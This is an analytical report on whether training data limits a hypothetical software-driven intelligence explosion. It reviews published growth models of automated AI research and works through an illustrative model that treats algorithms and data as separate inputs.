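# Can automated AI research expand the supply of training data? Data in models of a software-driven intelligence explosion

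## The question: is training data part of what AI research can improve?

A software-driven intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems take over the research that improves AI, while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. Economists and forecasters have built growth models of this process, most of which divide the sources of AI progress into computing power, or "compute", and everything else, which they call software. Software therefore includes better training data, meaning the text, demonstrations and practice tasks from which a model learns. For instance, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists data beside algorithms, code and research processes as things that software advances improve. The growth models usually leave out where the better data comes from.

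The omission matters because AI may be much better at improving some kinds of software than others. An automated AI researcher, an AI system that does the work of a human AI researcher or engineer, can write and test a new training method without help from outside the data centre. It is much less clear whether it can produce an accurate record of how people run a factory. Suppose, as an invented example, that software improvements cut the compute needed for a given capability fourfold every year, with a factor of two coming from algorithms and a factor of two from data that people supply. Automated researchers then do ten years of work in one. That year's gain is about a millionfold (4 to the power of 10) if they can improve both, but about a thousandfold (2 to the power of 10) if they can improve only algorithms and the data stays the same. The smaller gain also slows later research, because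 each round depends on the AI that the previous round produced. A feedback loop that looks explosive when AI can improve both may therefore fade when it can improve only algorithms.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a journalist's account, describes two camps among people who follow the question closely. One expects AI to start transforming the world within months of automating its own improvement. The other expects the necessary steps to take perhaps five years, perhaps 20 or more. Both camps think that further discoveries have to come first, but they disagree about how much real-world data those discoveries require.

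### What a model learns from

A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published by the British government, describes how this is usually done. Developers first collect raw material from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and put the rest into a standard format. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples. With text, the model is trained to predict what comes next. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

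Post-training makes the base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. This data often consists of demonstrations, such as a worked solution to a mathematics problem or a record of an accountant building a spreadsheet. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The scores may come from human preferences or, for subjects like mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

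RL stretches the ordinary meaning of "data", because the model writes the attempts it learns from and developers supply the setting. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI labs and the start-ups that sell to them, define an RL environment as the actions available to the model and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task adds an instruction and a grader. One environment might be a code repository with a bug, where the grader runs a set of tests. Another might be a working copy of the Airbnb website, where the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates. Developers can also save the successful attempts and use them as demonstrations for fine-tuning.

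Unlike text, tasks of this sort become less useful as a model improves. A model learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts, so it learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. Several people Barber and Denain spoke to wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, and one suggestion was to retire a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. A developer whose models are improving quickly therefore needs a steady supply of harder tasks to keep RL working. In what follows, "data" includes these tasks.

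### Software progress and the feedback loop

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress by how much training compute it saves. If a new technique lets a developer reach the same performance with a quarter of the training compute, the technique has a compute efficiency gain of four. The developer's "effective compute" is its actual compute multiplied by that gain, which is the amount it would have needed to do equally well with the old methods.

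This definition covers any kind of technique, including a better way of encoding word order or a better filter for removing junk web pages. Many writers call all of this "algorithmic progress", though the term fits only the part that comes from model design and training methods. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues for separating the contributions of compute, algorithms and data, because data explains much of what people credit to algorithms.

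Forecasters who divide AI progress into compute and software mostly include the quantity of data under compute and its quality under software. Training compute rises roughly with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text it reads, so when developers trained bigger models on more text, forecasters counted the result as growth in compute. A forecast that holds compute fixed while software improves rapidly therefore makes an assumption about both the quantity and the quality of data.

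Chan and colleagues break the loop into two parts. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The effective workforce can grow because software improvements let models run on less compute, so that the same chips support more copies, or because each copy does better work. Software matters more than hardware here because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips and data centres take years.

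Research also tends to get harder, however, as people use up the easy ideas. Progress accelerates if each round adds more research capacity than the rising difficulty consumes, and slows if it adds less. Growth models express this balance as a single number, the returns to research effort, or *r*. Chan and colleagues also name data, along with compute, among the frictions that could slow the loop, so their account treats data both as something that research improves and as something that research needs. The more easily the loop can produce data, the less data should limit it, but the growth models don't address how far data is a product of the loop and how far it is a limit.

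The answer does not necessarily imply a slower loop. Epoch AI points out that some important algorithmic improvements bring their full benefit only in larger training runs, which are impossible when hardware is fixed. Improvements in data may depend less on scale. If so, automated researchers might conceivably drive an intelligence explosion largely by building better RL environments. Epoch's writer does not know how far that could go, and notes that gains from data might also depend on scale.

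### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Running out of data" can mean several things. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026), Tom Davidson uses a division he credits to Herbie Bradley.

A shortage of quantity means that a developer needs more of a kind of data it already has, such as more articles like those on Wikipedia or more programming environments of the same difficulty. A shortage of quality means that the data covers the right skill but shows it done too poorly, or sets tasks that are too easy. Adding an expert's step-by-step solution to a hard mathematics problem would improve quality, and so would deleting bad solutions, even though that leaves less data. A shortage of coverage means that the data lacks some skills altogether. One of Davidson's examples is operating factory machinery. A subtler one is building a financial model in Excel when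 the developer has only finished spreadsheets, which don't show the order in which the analyst did things or what she tried and abandoned.

The Excel case shows why a large amount of text can be misleading, since there may be thousands of pages about a job and no record of anyone doing it. Programming is unusual because the work itself is text, which is one reason to be careful about generalising from models' rapid progress there.

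As long as the available data is worse than what a top expert could produce, a developer can improve its quality by paying the expert. Davidson calls the best quality that developers can easily get from human experts, and from the things experts have built, the human-quality ceiling. Above it, AI has to construct better examples than any it has seen. Davidson thinks this is possible, because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it, but he expects progress to be harder above the ceiling than below it.

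### Collecting more, making more, needing less

A developer short of data can license archives, pay specialists to write demonstrations, or record people at work. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras, four months would yield about 300 years of experience. Automated researchers could plan such a project and process the results, but the recording would still take four months, and the 1,000 people would have to agree to take part.

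The developer can also make synthetic data, which is training data that an AI model produces rather than data recorded from people or the world. In mathematics, a model can write many problems and solutions, and the developer keeps those that pass a check. RL environments also count when AI builds them. All of this can happen inside a data centre at machine speed, so much depends on how well it works. But a model that thinks for a long time to write one excellent demonstration is using chips that could have run an experiment, and in a software-driven explosion the number of chips barely grows.

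The remaining option is to need less data. Today's models are much less sample-efficient than people, meaning they need more data to learn a skill. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, according to Transformer, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed many orders of magnitude more. If researchers found a training method that needed a tenth of the examples, a developer with 1,000 demonstrations would be in nearly the same position as if it had gathered 9,000 more.

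An improvement of this kind is an algorithm by any ordinary definition, but it acts like extra data, so asking whether automated researchers could improve data or "only" algorithms poses a false choice. Research can also produce data directly, as when a procedure generates and checks synthetic problems. Davidson counts synthetic data among the routes to better sample efficiency, since he cares about how much *real-world* data a system needs to learn a job. The recent success of RL also depended on both algorithms and data. It required new training methods, but Millidge observes that it also required base models good enough to succeed at some tasks by themselves, and he credits that largely to data.

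A more useful division is between work that automated researchers can do with the chips and information they already have and work that requires waiting for something from the outside world. Generating data and reducing the amount needed are mostly the first kind, while collecting data is mostly the second.

Learning from less data substitutes well for having more of it. It may also partly substitute for quality, because a learner as efficient as a person could presumably cope with data as messy as people learn from. It is harder to substitute for coverage. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, objects that any multiple of zero is still zero, so a more efficient learner has no data to learn from where nobody has recorded a task in usable form. The arithmetic is right, but it leaves open how many tasks have no usable data and how many have a little that current methods waste.

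Davidson's conclusion that data will not stop an explosion relies heavily on better sample efficiency. Humans prove that far better sample efficiency is possible, but Davidson concedes that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training language models has improved over time, so the historical record gives limited support to either side. His confidence rests more on the number of ways to improve it, and on how hard automated researchers would look for them, than on an existing trend.

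### When a shortage would matter

Arguments about data often go wrong by mixing up different periods. Davidson separates the period leading up to automated AI research, the software-driven explosion that might follow, and the later spread of AI through the rest of the economy.

Data could delay the run-up, and to some extent it already does. Davidson thinks limits on quantity and quality are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. Models have plenty of computer code to learn from, but much less data that shows good research judgement, such as choosing which experiment to run next or when to give up on an idea. If skills learned in RL continue to transfer poorly between tasks, companies may have to build RL environments for most of the varied work that AI researchers do. But Chan and colleagues note that AI companies know that work better than anyone and have unmatched data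 on it.

During the explosion, however, the AI must improve at the job it is already doing. Automated researchers can change a training method, observe the result and learn from it, without waiting for a clinical trial or a harvest. They can also reuse the same training data across experiments, which is why Davidson expects little trouble with data quantity. He worries more about the human-quality ceiling and about the lack of data on techniques that the AI has only just invented. Today's models understand standard designs because they learned from millions of human-written explanations and examples, but a new design would have none.

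The question of whether training data cover a task is clearest when AI spreads from AI research to other work. An AI that excels at AI research may have no training data from inside a law firm or a chip factory. Reed's main argument concerns this stage. He accepts that AI may automate its own research but denies that it would quickly master everything else. The evidence from self-driving cars, which sceptics often cite, also bears mostly on this stage. Neither Reed's argument nor this evidence shows that the explosion would fail to start.

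The main subject here is the explosion itself, because the growth models describe that period. It has no sharp starting point, but Davidson places the start where a company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. He expects the AIs to reach that level by being faster and far more numerous than people, while still learning less from each example. If so, the explosion would begin with some of the run-up's shortages unsolved, possibly including research judgement.

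## How existing growth models treat data

### The idea-production equation

Most growth models of a software-driven intelligence explosion use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves technology. The speed of improvement depends on how much research people do and on how far the technology has already come. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, write it for AI software like this:

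dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1 − β)

S is the level of software, dS/dt is the speed at which it improves, R is research effort and *a* is a constant. Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as being able to run twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers getting in each other's way: twice as many people working in parallel produce less than twice as much, so λ is below 1. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by S, which gives the percentage growth rate:

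growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

If research effort stays the same and β is above zero, growth slows as software improves. People have avoided this slowdown so far by adding researchers and computers every year.

Once AI does the research, R depends on S. Davidson and Houlden make the supply of research labour proportional to S and combine it with a fixed supply of compute for experiments, so that research effort rises with S^α, where α (alpha) is the weight of labour in research. The more that research depends on experiments that need scarce chips, the lower α is and the weaker the feedback. Putting this into the growth equation gives:

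growth rate of S ∝ S^(λα − β)

Growth accelerates if λα is larger than β and fades if it is smaller. The returns to research effort, *r*, equal λα/β, so the threshold is *r* = 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the same threshold without exponents in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine one AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two AIs. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

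| Doubling of efficiency | Papers needed if progress fades | Months | Papers needed if progress accelerates | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1 AI at work) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second (2 AIs) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third (4 AIs) | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both cases. In the fading case, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, but the workforce only doubles, so progress slows. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the one before, so progress speeds up. These cases correspond to an *r* of about 0.6 and 1.7. If each doubling took exactly twice as many papers as the one before, *r* would be 1 and every doubling would take two months.

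Software progress can be fast even while it is slowing. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the first doubling takes one month and *r* is 0.7. Ignoring the losses from parallel work, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. With an *r* of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so a 30-day doubling is followed by doublings of 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

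Taken literally, the accelerating case produces infinitely good software after eight months. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by adding a ceiling. Each time software doubles, they subtract a fixed amount from *r*, chosen so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. Their median guesses of 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β put *r* at 1.2, so each of the first few doublings takes only about 3% less time than the one before. The median ceiling is about 44 doublings away, so *r* falls below 1 after roughly seven doublings, and progress slows from there. Because the median *r* starts close to 1, a modest error about data could put it below 1 from the start.

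### Models that count data as software

In the Forethought report, Eth and Davidson describe two sources of AI progress. One is "using more computational power (and more data)", and the other is better software, including techniques for obtaining high-quality data. To study an explosion on fixed hardware, they remove the first source, so their model leaves out data quantity along with hardware growth but keeps data quality as a product of research.

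A better training method and a better set of accounting demonstrations both raise S, and the equation treats them as the same kind of output. In the equation, automated AI researchers produce both at the same rate, and both get harder to find at the same rate. Eth and Davidson had some reason to think that AI could help with data. They list models writing high-quality training data for themselves among the ways AI was already assisting researchers in 2025. But the equation doesn't limit how much AI can help with data, or make a developer wait for people to supply the data that AI can't.

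Davidson and Houlden also treat data this way. They attribute half of recent AI progress to compute and half to software, and they count data as part of software. They don't model how AI systems improve software, so, as they note, their model doesn't distinguish between generating synthetic data and designing new algorithms. In a footnote, they suggest treating synthetic data as a way to get more capability from a fixed supply of compute. They assume that each doubling of effective compute will improve capabilities as much as it did in the past, but they say this may be too optimistic because developers may now have to spend a lot of compute on generating good data, which they didn't previously need to do.

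Data also has a large effect on Davidson and Houlden's estimate of how far software could improve. They ask how much more efficiently a human brain could learn, and several of the possible gains involve data. A brain has perhaps 100 trillion synapses but takes in only about a billion "data points" in 30 years, far fewer per synapse than the number per parameter that works best for language models. They estimate that correcting this could make learning 10 to 100,000 times more efficient. Spending more of a lifetime on relevant material might bring a further gain of 3 to 10 times, and better material another 3 to 300 times, partly because AI could write demonstrations of superhuman performance.

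These three items multiply to a gain of between about 90 and 300 million times. On a logarithmic scale, that is at least half of the room for improvement they find beyond human learning, before they trim the top of the range to avoid double counting. If automated researchers couldn't produce such data, the ceiling would be much lower and *r* would fall faster as software approached it. So a model with no variable for data still depends on AI being able to supply a lot of it.

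Davidson's earlier takeoff model, from 2023, covers more of the economy. Davidson and Houlden describe it as adding hardware research, rising spending on compute and the gradual automation of research tasks. Both this model and Epoch AI's GATE model use effective compute to calculate how much work AI can do, and neither includes data as a separate variable in that calculation.

Newer forecasting models describe the work inside an AI company in more detail, and some separate coding from research judgement. This helps forecasters work out which researchers AI can replace, but it doesn't by itself cover training data. A forecaster who adds this detail but leaves data out is still assuming, in effect, that data improves in step with algorithms.

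### Estimates of *r*, and the data hidden in them

Forecasters estimate *r* from the years when people did the research, because nobody can observe it after full automation. They compare how many times software doubled with how many times cumulative research effort doubled. When both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

Both Forethought analyses start from Epoch AI's work on computer vision. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and arrived at a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The Forethought report also gives Epoch's central estimates for computer chess (0.8), linear programming (1.1), the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (1.6) and programs that solve logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems (3.5). The reinforcement learning estimate concerns how much data a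 system needs in order to learn, whereas the vision estimate concerns training compute. The reinforcement learning estimate is therefore some evidence that research can reduce the need for data at a good rate, although Eth and Davidson consider it less relevant than computer vision to the most advanced AI.

A count of researchers is a crude measure of effort because it leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields and changes in the average researcher's ability. Eth and Davidson first widen their best guess to between 1 and 4, to allow for new capabilities and for improvements made after pretraining. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would stop growing.

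Davidson and Houlden go through the corrections one at a time:

- They double the vision estimate from 1.4 to 2.8, because a more efficient training run can produce a more capable model as well as a cheaper one.
- Fine-tuning, prompting and other improvements after pretraining raise it to 4.
- The end of growth in compute for experiments lowers it to 3.
- The loss of larger hardware, on which researchers had been finding new ideas, lowers it to 1.7.
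- A further reduction, for progress between now and full automation, brings it to 1.2.

They draw *r* from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a probability of about 60% that it starts above 1. The sizes of several corrections are judgements based on little measurement. None of the five corrections accounts for how much of the past improvement came from data, or whether automated researchers could keep supplying it.

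The estimated returns to research also depend on the measure of software progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several measures. One widely used estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance in pretraining falls threefold a year. A more recent estimate from Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which also covers post-training, is tenfold. Another study found only 1.5-fold progress a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort tripled each year, which gives returns of 1 for threefold progress, about 2.1 for tenfold, and about 0.4 and 0.8 for the two lowest rates. Faster measured progress raises the estimated returns unless research effort was also growing faster than people thought.

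These figures aren't directly comparable with Davidson and Houlden's *r*, because Cunningham and colleagues measure software by the training compute it saves. Their condition for acceleration also depends on how much a software improvement raises capabilities and how much that rise adds to research effort. Davidson and Houlden build both effects into their units of software.

All of these estimates count better data as software progress, in the numerator, but the denominator usually contains only researchers, or a mixture of researchers and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues' measure of research effort includes human researchers, compute for experiments and the compute that runs AI researchers, but not purchases of data. If a developer doubles its spending on demonstrations by specialists and its models improve, the improvement is attributed to research, even if the researchers contributed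 nothing unusual that year. The resulting estimate of *r* is too high as a guide to what automated researchers could do without those specialists.

The size of the overestimate depends on how much past progress came from data and on who or what produced that data. If researchers found better data by writing filters for web pages, the usual calculation correctly attributes the resulting gains to their work, though the same gains may not happen again.

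### Data as a separate input

Cunningham and colleagues do include data in their model, in which capabilities (C) depend on efficiency (A), training compute (T) and data (D). Capable AI helps researchers improve A, which raises C again, and so on. They describe the strength of each step with an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same.

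To find the strength of a loop, they multiply the elasticities along it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a 1% rise in efficiency improves capabilities by 0.5%, and that a 1% rise in capabilities speeds up research by 1%. Going round the loop, a 1% rise in efficiency speeds up research by 0.5%. Cunningham and colleagues add this to the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, and progress accelerates when the total is above 1:

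(direct effect of A on research) + (effect of A on C) × (effect of C on research) > 1

In Jones's equation the direct effect is 1 − β. If β is 0.4, the direct effect is 0.6 and the invented loop brings the total to 1.1, just enough for acceleration. As before, the loop has to be stronger than β, but its strength is now the product of the two elasticities instead of λα.

Adding data doesn't change the formula, because this version of the model takes the supply of data as given. A new term would appear only if better software led to more data, which then fed back into research. But data can change the numbers that go into the formula. If capabilities need both efficient training and good data, and only training keeps improving, each further improvement in training raises capabilities less. In the invented example, the effect of efficiency on capabilities might fall from 0.5% to 0.3%, which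 would bring the total to 0.9, and progress would fade. So a loop that is strong enough to accelerate today can become too weak later, even if no new obstacle appears and the amount of data doesn't fall.

The extra variable doesn't entirely separate data from software. Cunningham and colleagues call A "algorithmic efficiency", but they define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Better data also reduces the compute needed, so a modeller who took A from the usual measurements and then added D could count the same improvement twice. The paper's future work includes distinguishing the quality of data from its quantity, and giving data its own research sector alongside software and hardware.

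Cunningham and colleagues also consider AI that improves faster at developing training methods than at other work. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to feed back into AI research for efficiency to accelerate, so a shortage of data about ordinary jobs could hold back the broad ones without stopping the feedback loop. This model formalizes the distinction between a shortage that stops an explosion and one that delays its effects on the rest of the economy.

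#### Paying for data with revenue

In a further version of the model, the supply of data depends on AI progress instead of being set from outside. Better AI produces more revenue, a developer spends some of it on data, and the data makes the AI better. The same mechanism works for chips, and it can operate within one company or across the whole economy. Growth can also generate data as a by-product.

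The strength of the data part is again the product of two numbers, the percentage by which 1% better capabilities raise revenue and the percentage by which 1% more data raises capabilities. With invented values of 1 and 0.2, the data part contributes 0.2 towards the total of 1 needed for acceleration. In principle, the loops through revenue could be strong enough to cause acceleration without automated research. For a software-driven explosion, in which the number of chips barely grows, the data part is the more interesting one, because a developer short of chips could still pay more people to write demonstrations.

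Cunningham and colleagues assume that data accumulates in proportion to output, so a 10% rise in output raises the rate of accumulation by 10%. This simplification is standard for machines and buildings but less safe for data. Few people can write a good demonstration of frontier research, and a developer that suddenly wants ten times as many of them may mostly raise their pay. Earning and spending the money also takes time. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the research loop, and they leave out the economic loops when they put numbers into the model.

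The paper's diagrams omit a more direct route, in which automated researchers could build RL environments or write synthetic data themselves, without waiting for revenue. The paper does raise this possibility in its discussion, where it suggests that filtering pretraining data looks like a one-time gain, while post-training data may be easier to expand and automate. But in the equations, AI gets more data only through output. The model therefore includes data that developers buy but leaves out data that automated research produces, even though the latter could sustain a software-driven explosion.

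### Splitting the software term

Herbie Bradley, who also suggested dividing shortages into quantity, quality and coverage, made a more practical proposal in May 2026. He would split the algorithmic progress term in two, with one part for data, and model the data part by the growth of spending on data.

Separating data from algorithms lets a model treat the two as responding differently to automation. The effect on the pace of progress depends on how they combine. If their gains multiply, slow progress on data removes only data's own contribution. If each is a bottleneck for the other, slow progress on data also limits the gains from algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues work through an example of such a bottleneck, though with two algorithms rather than with algorithms and data. In their example, training requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one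 of them. A tenfold improvement in that process reduces the total compute from 100 units to 55, but another tenfold improvement reduces it only to 50.5. They call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because of the process that AI can't improve.

Spending is a convenient measure because a company knows what it pays for demonstrations and RL environments, whereas there is no agreed unit for data quality. But spending is price multiplied by quantity. It might double because a developer has replaced students with senior engineers, which may produce better data, or because a competitor wants the same engineers, in which case the developer gets nothing extra. Cunningham and colleagues face the same problem with research budgets, and they subtract price growth from spending growth. Doing this for data would require a price index that adjusts for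 quality, and they found hardly any public estimates even of what AI companies spend.

Data made by AI fits the proposal less well. Its main cost is computing time, which a company may record as spending on research rather than on data. If automated researchers took over building RL environments, recorded spending on data could fall while the supply rose. Spending is therefore probably a better guide to the data supply before full automation than during the intelligence explosion.

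### The argument that data needs no separate term

Davidson disagrees that a model needs to explain where more data will come from. In his 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, published by Forethought, he argues that software progress already means getting the same capabilities from less data as well as less compute. A forecast that extrapolates software progress doesn't require more data, any more than it requires more chips.

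Davidson and Houlden give a reason to expect compute savings and data savings to go together. Developers who use compute efficiently increase model size and training data in equal proportion. If a new technique gives the same performance from a model half the size, the smaller model also needs about half the data, so training compute falls to about a quarter. On this reasoning, a fourfold gain in compute efficiency also halves the need for data. However, the calculation applies only to techniques that work by making models smaller, and some efficiency gains come about in other ways. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ho and others that supports Davidson's position, which found that most algorithmic progress in language models improved data efficiency. They contrast it with work by Millidge and others that treats a lack of good data as a possible bottleneck.

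Davidson recognises that the argument is weaker for data quality. He thinks it quite plausible that much of measured software progress came from better data, and that forecasts like his own have been too aggressive if such improvements become much harder during an explosion. He replies that improving data above the human-quality ceiling will be harder, but he expects the difficulty to stay about the same from then on. He argues the same about the lack of human writing on techniques that AI invents.

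In the growth equation, a handicap that is the same at every stage lowers the constant *a* but does not change the exponents. If successive doublings would have taken 8, 6 and 4.5 months, and data problems make each of them 50% longer, they take 12, 9 and 6.75 months. Progress is slower but still accelerates, and *r* is unchanged. A handicap that grows from one doubling to the next acts like a higher β and can push *r* below 1.

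So the disagreement comes down to whether good data gets harder to make as AI improves, and by how much. Davidson argues that the difficulty stays roughly constant, but he has no measurements of it above the human-quality ceiling. It could go either way, because better AI should be better at setting and checking hard problems, but the problems also have to be harder to teach it anything. Using a model with a separate term for data doesn't resolve this question, but the forecaster does have to choose a number for it.

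Davidson is more worried about a limit that he classes as compute, which is that some software improvements bring their full benefit only in larger training runs. He writes in the Forethought essay that if software progress would be half as fast without growth in training compute, *r* would be half as large, which could well prevent an explosion. Halving the median of 1.2 would give 0.6. But Davidson and Houlden had already reduced their estimate from 3 to 1.7 for much the same reason, so halving 1.2 would probably count part of the problem twice.

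## A worked model with data as a separate variable

The standard model needs only a small change to give data its own equation. The version below is this report's own illustration. Its data equation isn't based on an empirical estimate, so the model illustrates how the parts interact and its numbers aren't a forecast.

Let software be the product of two things:

S = A × Q

A is the level of algorithms and Q is the level of training data, each measured by the compute it saves. If a new training method halves the compute needed for a given result, A doubles. If a better dataset does the same, Q doubles. If both happen, S rises fourfold. Each grows by the rule that the existing models apply to software as a whole:

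growth rate of A = c_A × R^λ × A^(−β_A)

growth rate of Q = c_Q × R^λ × Q^(−β_Q)

R is research effort. The constants c_A and c_Q set how much a given effort achieves, and the exponents β_A and β_Q set how quickly each kind of improvement gets harder to find. After full automation on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to S, as in the existing models. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the same step, with research labour equal to compute multiplied by efficiency. He notes that such a model describes an explosion of labour but omits gains in intelligence, so it is something of a lower bound.

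The exponent λ here allows for both duplicated work among parallel researchers and the shortage of chips for experiments. Davidson and Houlden use a separate exponent for the chip shortage. Multiplying their median values for the two exponents, 0.6 and 0.5, gives a λ of 0.3.

Algorithms and data now have separate returns to research:

r_A = λ/β_A and r_Q = λ/β_Q

If r_A is 0.6, a doubling of cumulative research effort gives 0.6 of a doubling in algorithms, or an improvement of about 50%.

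### Data that AI can't improve

Suppose automated researchers can't improve the data and nobody else does. Q then stays constant, research effort rises only with A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β_A). Progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β_A, which means r_A must be above 1 by itself. How quickly data improved in the past makes no difference.

A more realistic assumption is that people go on supplying better data at a steady rate, *g*. If r_A is above 1, progress accelerates anyway. If r_A is below 1, growth settles at a constant rate, which takes two steps to find. Research effort grows as fast as software, and in the long run algorithms grow r_A times as fast as research effort. The growth of software is therefore *g* plus r_A times itself, which gives:

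long-run growth rate of S = g/(1 − r_A)

With an r_A of 0.6, software grows 2.5 times as fast as the data. If better data alone would double software once a year, better data and AI research together would double it 2.5 times a year. AI research speeds up growth, but the pace still depends on the data people supply.

The amplification gets very large as r_A approaches 1. At r_A = 0.95 it is twentyfold, so one doubling a year from data would eventually become 20 doublings a year, or about a millionfold annual gain. Economists wouldn't call that explosive, because the growth rate stops rising, but the distinction would hardly matter to people living through it. If algorithms were doubling software once a year at the start, however, they would take about 14 years to reach half their final pace.

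### Data that AI improves too

If the AI workforce improves both algorithms and data, each doubling of cumulative effort doubles A r_A times and Q r_Q times. Software therefore doubles r_A + r_Q times, and progress accelerates if the sum is above 1:

r_A + r_Q > 1

The two loops can sustain progress together even if neither could alone. If r_A and r_Q are both 0.6, progress from either algorithms or data alone would fade, but the sum is 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1.

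The result follows from adding up research effort over time. Let E be the running total of R^λ. The two growth equations make A rise as E^(1/β_A) and Q as E^(1/β_Q) once E is large. Software is their product, and E grows at a speed proportional to S^λ, so:

dE/dt ∝ E^(r_A + r_Q)

An exponent above 1 means that E, and software with it, grows by a rising percentage.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a general condition for two linked kinds of research, which they apply to the efficiency of training AI and the efficiency of running it. In the notation used here, progress accelerates if:

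(β_A − λ) × (β_Q − λ) < λ²

The left side multiplies the amounts by which the two loops fall short on their own, and the right side measures how much they reinforce each other. In the example, both β values are 0.5 and λ is 0.3, so the condition holds because 0.04 is less than 0.09. The condition simplifies to r_A + r_Q > 1.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the idea to a network of research sectors. They find that progress in one sector can offset diminishing returns in another. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in finite time. They don't treat data as a sector, but the result is a reason to take even partial automation of data work seriously.

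### A one-time slowdown and a change in the threshold

Data could become harder to improve through a fall in c_Q or a rise in β_Q. If c_Q falls, each improvement takes longer. For example, improvements in data might take twice as long as before once AI passes the human-quality ceiling. If β_Q rises, the difficulty grows faster with every improvement. As with software as a whole, only the rise in β_Q moves the threshold, because r_Q contains β_Q but not c_Q.

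The next table follows the example in which r_A and r_Q are both 0.6. It assumes that the first doubling of software takes one month if AI improves algorithms and data equally well, and it leaves out any limit on how good software can get. In cases with an outside supply of data, that supply is enough to double software once a year.

| What happens to data | Months to the first thousandfold gain in software | Months to the next thousandfold gain |
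|---|---|---|
| AI improves it as easily as algorithms | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| AI improves it, but c_Q is half as large | 12 | 8.6 |
| AI improves it, but β_Q is twice as large | 12 | 15 |
| Only people improve it, at a steady rate | 24 | 35 |
| It stays the same | 44 | 176 |

Either halving c_Q or doubling β_Q delays the first thousandfold gain from 8.6 months to 12. The next thousandfold gain takes less time than the first if c_Q was halved, and more if β_Q was doubled. Observers of a real explosion might therefore be able to tell from early results that data was slowing it down, but not whether the explosion would fade.

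Halving c_Q halves the growth in data, but algorithms keep improving, so each doubling of software takes only about a third longer at first. The delay later rises to about 41%, because more of the total gain has to come from algorithms and the easier algorithmic improvements run out sooner.

A one-time fall in c_Q does not change the threshold, but a fall of the same percentage every time Q doubles is equivalent to a larger β_Q. In the example, r_A + r_Q falls to 1 if each doubling of Q makes research on data about 16% less productive, on top of the difficulty that β_Q already includes. Progress would still accelerate, though more weakly, with a loss of 10% per doubling, but would fade with a loss of 20%.

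Davidson's argument that the human-quality ceiling causes a one-time slowdown implies that c_Q falls and β_Q doesn't change. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, he also describes how β_Q could fall. Data may already be getting harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, in which case the historical trend includes that growing difficulty. Once AI is past the ceiling, the extra difficulty would stop growing, and *r* would be higher than the trend suggests. He leans towards the one-time slowdown because extracting what experts already know seems different in kind from constructing something better. This judgement about the nature of the work doesn't rule out β_Q rising for another reason, such as tasks becoming harder to check.

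### How much of *r* belongs to algorithms

The published estimates of *r* cover software as a whole, so using them here requires splitting them. In the past, research effort grew because companies added people and chips. If research effort and algorithms both grew at steady rates, the growth equation for A requires that λ times the growth of effort equal β_A times the growth of algorithms. Rearranging gives:

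r_A = growth rate of algorithms / growth rate of research effort

*r* is the same ratio for all software. If algorithms supplied a share *s* of past software progress, they grew at *s* times the rate of software, and therefore:

r_A = s × r

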